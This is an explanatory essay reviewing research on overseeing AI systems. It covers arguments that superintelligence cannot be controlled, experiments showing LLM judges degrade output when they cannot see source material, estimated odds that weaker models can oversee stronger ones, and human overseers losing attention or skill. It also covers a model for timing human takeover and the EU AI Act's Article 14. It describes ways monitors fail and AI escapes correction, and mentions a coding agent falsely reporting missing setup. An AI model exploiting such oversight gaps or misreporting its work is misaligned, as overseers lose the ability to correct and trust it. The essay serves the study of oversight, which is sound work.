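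The paper with the slow chief executive calls meaningful control of superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but grants that formally verified systems might allow it if developers took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually. According to the paper, this would probably require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. If so, much of the problem lies in how companies behave, which theorems about programs cannot settle.

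### Side effects that outrun correction

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue that even an AI with good goals would eventually kill everyone. They have in mind an AI that maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without human help:

1. Such an AI affects its surroundings in far more ways than it can sense, model and correct.
2. Side effects that happen to help its parts survive and multiply will tend to persist and spread, even if nobody intended them.
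3. Machines and people need different conditions. Making computer chips, for example, takes temperatures above 1,400°C.
4. Therefore the AI will gradually change the Earth until people can't live there, and it will be unable to correct this.

Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines safety as keeping conditions on Earth within the range humans need to survive. In practice, "long term" means more than a thousand years.

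Readers on AI safety forums raised several objections. One said that the machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of Earth. Ellen replied that a population of machines would not decide this collectively, and that machines that stayed on Earth would save the resources needed to leave and so would multiply. The same reader noted that most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although they could, and suggested that a machine civilisation might use many redundant safeguards to maintain similar restraint. Ellen answered that cows and people need nearly the same environment, that almost every machine would have to comply, and that safeguards designed for one machine may not work on what it later becomes.

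Another reader thought that a well-designed AI would notice the danger and choose a different course. Ellen thought noticing it would not be enough, because the AI still couldn't track most of its own effects. Another complaint was that all this was asserted and not proved. The reply was that selection acts on every physical effect, but a system can control only the few effects it can sense and correct.

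That answer compares the wrong quantities. A controller only has to correct a machine's effects when they push the essential variables out of bounds. By Ellen's definition, these variables are conditions such as temperature and atmospheric oxygen, which change slowly on the scale of a planet and are easy to measure. A thousand untracked effects may cancel out or leave these conditions unchanged. Landry and Ellen would have to show that the harmful effects grow faster than anyone can correct them, and an inequality between two counts does not show this.

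*Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping a highly capable AI safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, and asks whether the AI wouldn't eventually reach an unsafe state. A constant risk would add up. If the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be about 37 percent. But if that annual risk halved every century, the chance of never having a disaster would be about 82 percent, however long the AI ran. The comparison is also weak because a perpetual motion machine would violate conservation of energy, while a controller can draw on an outside supply of energy for as long as it lasts.

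The argument is more convincing when the process of correction determines which variants survive. If monitors remove every harmful variant they can detect, only the harmful variants they can't detect remain, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. This could happen well within a thousand years, and to systems much simpler than the one Landry and Ellen describe. Control then depends on whether people and their tools can learn to detect these variants as fast as they appear.

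## Studies of people and programs overseeing AI

Companies already use people and programs to check what AI models produce, so researchers can measure how well this works, regardless of what the impossibility arguments imply about superintelligence. In one set of experiments, a program that checked an AI's work without seeing the information the AI had been given often made the results worse. The evidence on human overseers is more limited, but some of it suggests that their attention and skill decline as they get used to AI. European law will nevertheless require effective human oversight of many AI systems from December 2027.

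### A language model as the controller

A common way to check a language model's output is to have a second model, called the judge, evaluate it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the start-up Hosho, treated such a judge as a controller in Ashby's sense. They gave the same judge the same task in two conditions. The informed judge saw the output and the material the output had to be consistent with, such as a source document or a list of requirements, while the blind judge did not see that material.

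In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the AI answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give it. The blind judge looked at this answer three times and found nothing wrong. The informed judge pointed to a passage that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing material. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on 1,100 claims that people had already checked against a document. They averaged the share of unsupported claims each judge flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best judge without the material scored 59 percent, and the worst judge with it scored 78 percent.

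### When feedback makes the results worse

A judge becomes a controller only when something acts on its reports, so Kumar and colleagues had two small language models revise their responses after a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported faults. The models first wrote 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. After the revisions, the program counted how many requirements the responses met. Similar tests used factual questions and arithmetic problems.

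| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions right | Arithmetic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checking program's own report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, the models fixed 90 requirements they had missed but broke 331 they had met after feedback from the blind judge. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly criticised 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else. In a run with 300 responses, the damage built up over three rounds of blind feedback, lowering the share of requirements met from 85 to 68 percent.

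This was a harsh test because the blind judge received only the response, not the request, and few companies would set up a judge that way. Kumar and colleagues ran a follow-up in which the judge received the user's request with the checkable requirements removed, as if a company had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. They also tried a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Its blind feedback lowered scores on all three tasks, while its informed feedback raised them by 6 to 16 points.

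On factual questions, the blind judge did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, that instruction did the most harm, and the model turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a requirement by rereading it but has nothing to check a finished sum against, so the request just prompts it to change its answer.

### How much the judge needs to see

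When the judge saw only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source, it found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source, though with slightly more false alarms. Those sentences were nearly enough because they contained the information that affected its verdict.

Extra material sometimes made the judge perform worse. When it was mistakenly given another question's source, it raised about 21 false alarms per correct answer, compared with 12 when it had no source. A correct answer written by a person helped on questions with a single right answer, but not on news summaries. There, the judge scored 77 percent when it had the article and only 62 percent when it also had a good reference summary. An accurate summary can mention different facts from the reference summary, and the judge seems to have treated those differences as errors.

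### Whether cybernetics predicted this

Kumar and colleagues describe a blind judge as an error-controlled regulator, one that acts on deviations instead of their causes. They connect its poor results with Ashby's claim that such regulation can't be perfect. The comparison is a poor one because the blind judge in the instruction task had no target, so it could not tell what counted as an error. A thermostat is also error-controlled, but it has a thermometer and a target range.

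The checking program also did better than Gemini on every task in the table, though it reported only errors. The informed Claude judge did better than the program on questions and arithmetic, where the program could report only that an answer was wrong. Control by error therefore worked well when the error signal was accurate. The blind judge's problem was more like an inaccurate signal, as when a thermostat with a broken thermometer heats water that is already warm.

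Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions, divided into 83 clauses that each had a numerical threshold. They tested 81 clauses, and 32 met their threshold. The results at least went in the predicted direction for 50 clauses, went in the opposite direction for 18, and showed no clear effect for 13. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote it.

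The successful predictions were mostly that a judge does better when it sees the relevant material, and that acting on reports from a judge that hasn't seen it does harm. Both could be expected without Ashby's theory. The predictions that drew on information theory did badly. For instance, Kumar and colleagues expected the source to help most on questions with a greater variety of possible answers, but found no such pattern. The amount of information in the feedback didn't predict how much it helped either. The checking program produced fewer distinct reports than any judge that listed faults, but its reports helped more.

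One test addressed requisite variety directly. Requirements met fell by 12 points when the judge saw none of the requirements, but rose by 4.2 points when it saw 63 percent of them and by 4.8 points when it saw them all. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, but most people would expect the same result without knowing the law.

These failures count against the attempt to use Ashby's theorem to measure AI oversight. They don't refute the theorem itself, which sets a minimum and doesn't predict the size of any effect. Kumar and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the theory helped them organise their findings and decide where to look, but that the findings rest on the measurements alone.

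### Overseeing a more capable model

In those experiments, the judge was often a stronger model than the one it judged. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed. They gave models Elo ratings, as used in chess, and fitted curves to the results of four games between an overseer and the model it oversaw. In chess, a 400-point gap would give the stronger side about 91 percent of the points. At that gap, they estimated the overseer's chance of success at 52 percent in a debate, 14 percent in the party game Mafia, 10 percent in a code review and 9 percent in a war game. The chances fell further as the gap widened.

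These figures come from fitted curves and models that are now well behind the best. The weaker side had by far the best odds in the debate. The fivefold difference between the games may matter more than any single number, because it suggests that the choice of task affects an overseer's chances about as much as the gap in ability does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

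### Doctors who got used to AI

People who oversee AI may also become less able to do the work themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities it requires. They extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents. One of the studies they cite as evidence of lost skill is from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues published that study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor used the AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000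 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards the figure was 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 10).

Critics objected that the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so something else may have changed. The clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting examinations with and without AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time for a doctor to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

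Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the earlier rate without it. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without AI. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the AI to some doctors and not others, then testing both groups without it. Until then, the study is a reason to monitor doctors who use AI, but it is weak evidence that AI made the doctors in the study worse.

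### People who approve an agent's work

Most of the other studies that Mitchell and colleagues collect concern attention instead of lost skill. AI agents often ask for permission before taking a step, and users who see many such requests stop reading them closely. In one study, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own.

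The programmers' shortcuts are simplified models of the agent, and they save a lot of work. Relying on tests is sensible if the tests cover what matters, because the programmer can then check results without following every decision. A plan is a poorer guide because it is written before the agent runs into any problems.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer", a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Even on the first day, an overseer with every skill intact can approve a request without reading it. Few of the studies followed overseers long enough to see their ability decline, and some concern other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The difference between inattention and loss of skill matters because overseers can regain a lost skill only through practice, while a break or a shorter list of requests may restore their attention.

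To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that careless approvals can mislead developers who use them to train the next version of the system.

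Their suggested remedies include asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's, limiting the length of shifts, and making sure that reviewers don't gain from approving the work. Employers could also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Planted errors measure reviewers' performance directly, which most of the studies above did not. But employers could use the results to judge their staff. People also seem to dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce their reliance on AI.

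### When to take back control

A supervisor who can't watch an agent closely all day has to choose when to step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) bases that choice on the agent's recent errors. In one example, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown where it was. It later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it. Such errors may cluster because an agent that has made a false statement goes on to use it.

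Yan and colleagues describe the clustering with a Hawkes process, a model first developed in 1971 and since used for cyberattacks and financial markets. In its simplest form, the expected rate of errors at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a e^(−b(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier errors. Each error raises the rate by a, and the increase fades at a speed set by b.

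Suppose the background rate is 0.2 errors an hour, each error raises the rate by a = 1 per hour, and that increase decays exponentially at a rate of b = 2 per hour. Right after an isolated error the rate is 1.2 an hour, and an hour later it is about 0.34. Each error directly causes a/b = 0.5 further errors on average. Counting itself and all the later errors that follow from it, one original error therefore produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 errors. If a supervisor's checking halves a, the total drops to 1.33. Checking just after an error can therefore prevent later errors as well as the one it catches.

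Yan and colleagues used logs of coding agents working on five software projects to test whether past errors help to predict new ones. They fitted a model with a memory of earlier errors to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a model without memory, by 10 units of log-likelihood (90 percent interval 3 to 18), or about 1.2 times the likelihood per error. The model with memory also did better on a second set of 950 agent runs.

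The gain is modest, and the analysis was exploratory. The error labels were provisional, and the researchers had already tried out different versions of the model. Errors may also cluster because some sessions involve harder tasks, which produce more errors throughout even if no error leads to the next. In that case, a recent error would still be a good reason to look more closely, but checking would prevent fewer later errors than the model predicts.

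The rule for switching control has been tested only in simulation. A program learned when to hand work to the AI and when to return it to the person, weighing errors against the person's time and the number of handovers. It did better than leaving the person or the AI in charge throughout, and better than a similar program with no memory of errors. But Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of each error promptly and that work is more reliable under human direction. The experiments on automation failures cast doubt on the second assumption, at least for the first minutes after someone takes over a task they haven't been following. If the person needs time to catch up, the best moment to take over may come earlier than the model suggests, or the person may need to stay involved throughout.

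### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
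- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates hold even if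 the standards are late again. Systems already on the market before those dates generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a clinic could keep using an older AI system for colonoscopy that does not meet Article 14.

### Whether people can meet the requirement

Some of the listed abilities are easy to provide. A developer can add a stop button, and an employer can teach staff about over-reliance. But knowing about over-reliance may not prevent it, since people in the complacency experiments knew the automation was imperfect and still missed faults.

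Noticing abnormal behaviour and interpreting output correctly are harder. If people resemble the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, they need to see the evidence behind an output, though a short extract may be enough. A recruiter who sees only a score of 62 for an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong, but might be able to if the screen also showed the lines of the CV that lowered the score. Article 14's reference to suitable interface tools could cover such a display.

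In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose approval a system needs before it can act from one who can interrupt a system that runs by itself. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring the second role, together with a real capacity to intervene, so someone who routinely approves a system's actions is not necessarily an overseer in the legal sense. Lack of time can also prevent intervention, as with a car's emergency braking. Baum and Laux point out that people can still set the limits within which the brakes act, and adjust them after seeing how the car behaves. They expect this kind of advance control to suit AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

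AI agents are the hardest case. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the EU's AI Act if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. As of April 2026, the draft standard on human oversight had not reached public consultation, and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

The evidence therefore suggests that people can oversee a system as Article 14 requires when it does a narrow job, shows its evidence, and leaves time to reverse a mistake. No study discussed here shows that a person can do the same for an agent that takes hundreds of varied steps an hour, though none shows that it is impossible with good tools and firm limits on what the agent may do.

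Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so an organisation could formally comply with reviewers who catch very few. Planted errors would let regulators measure that share, but a precise estimate would require many of them. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.
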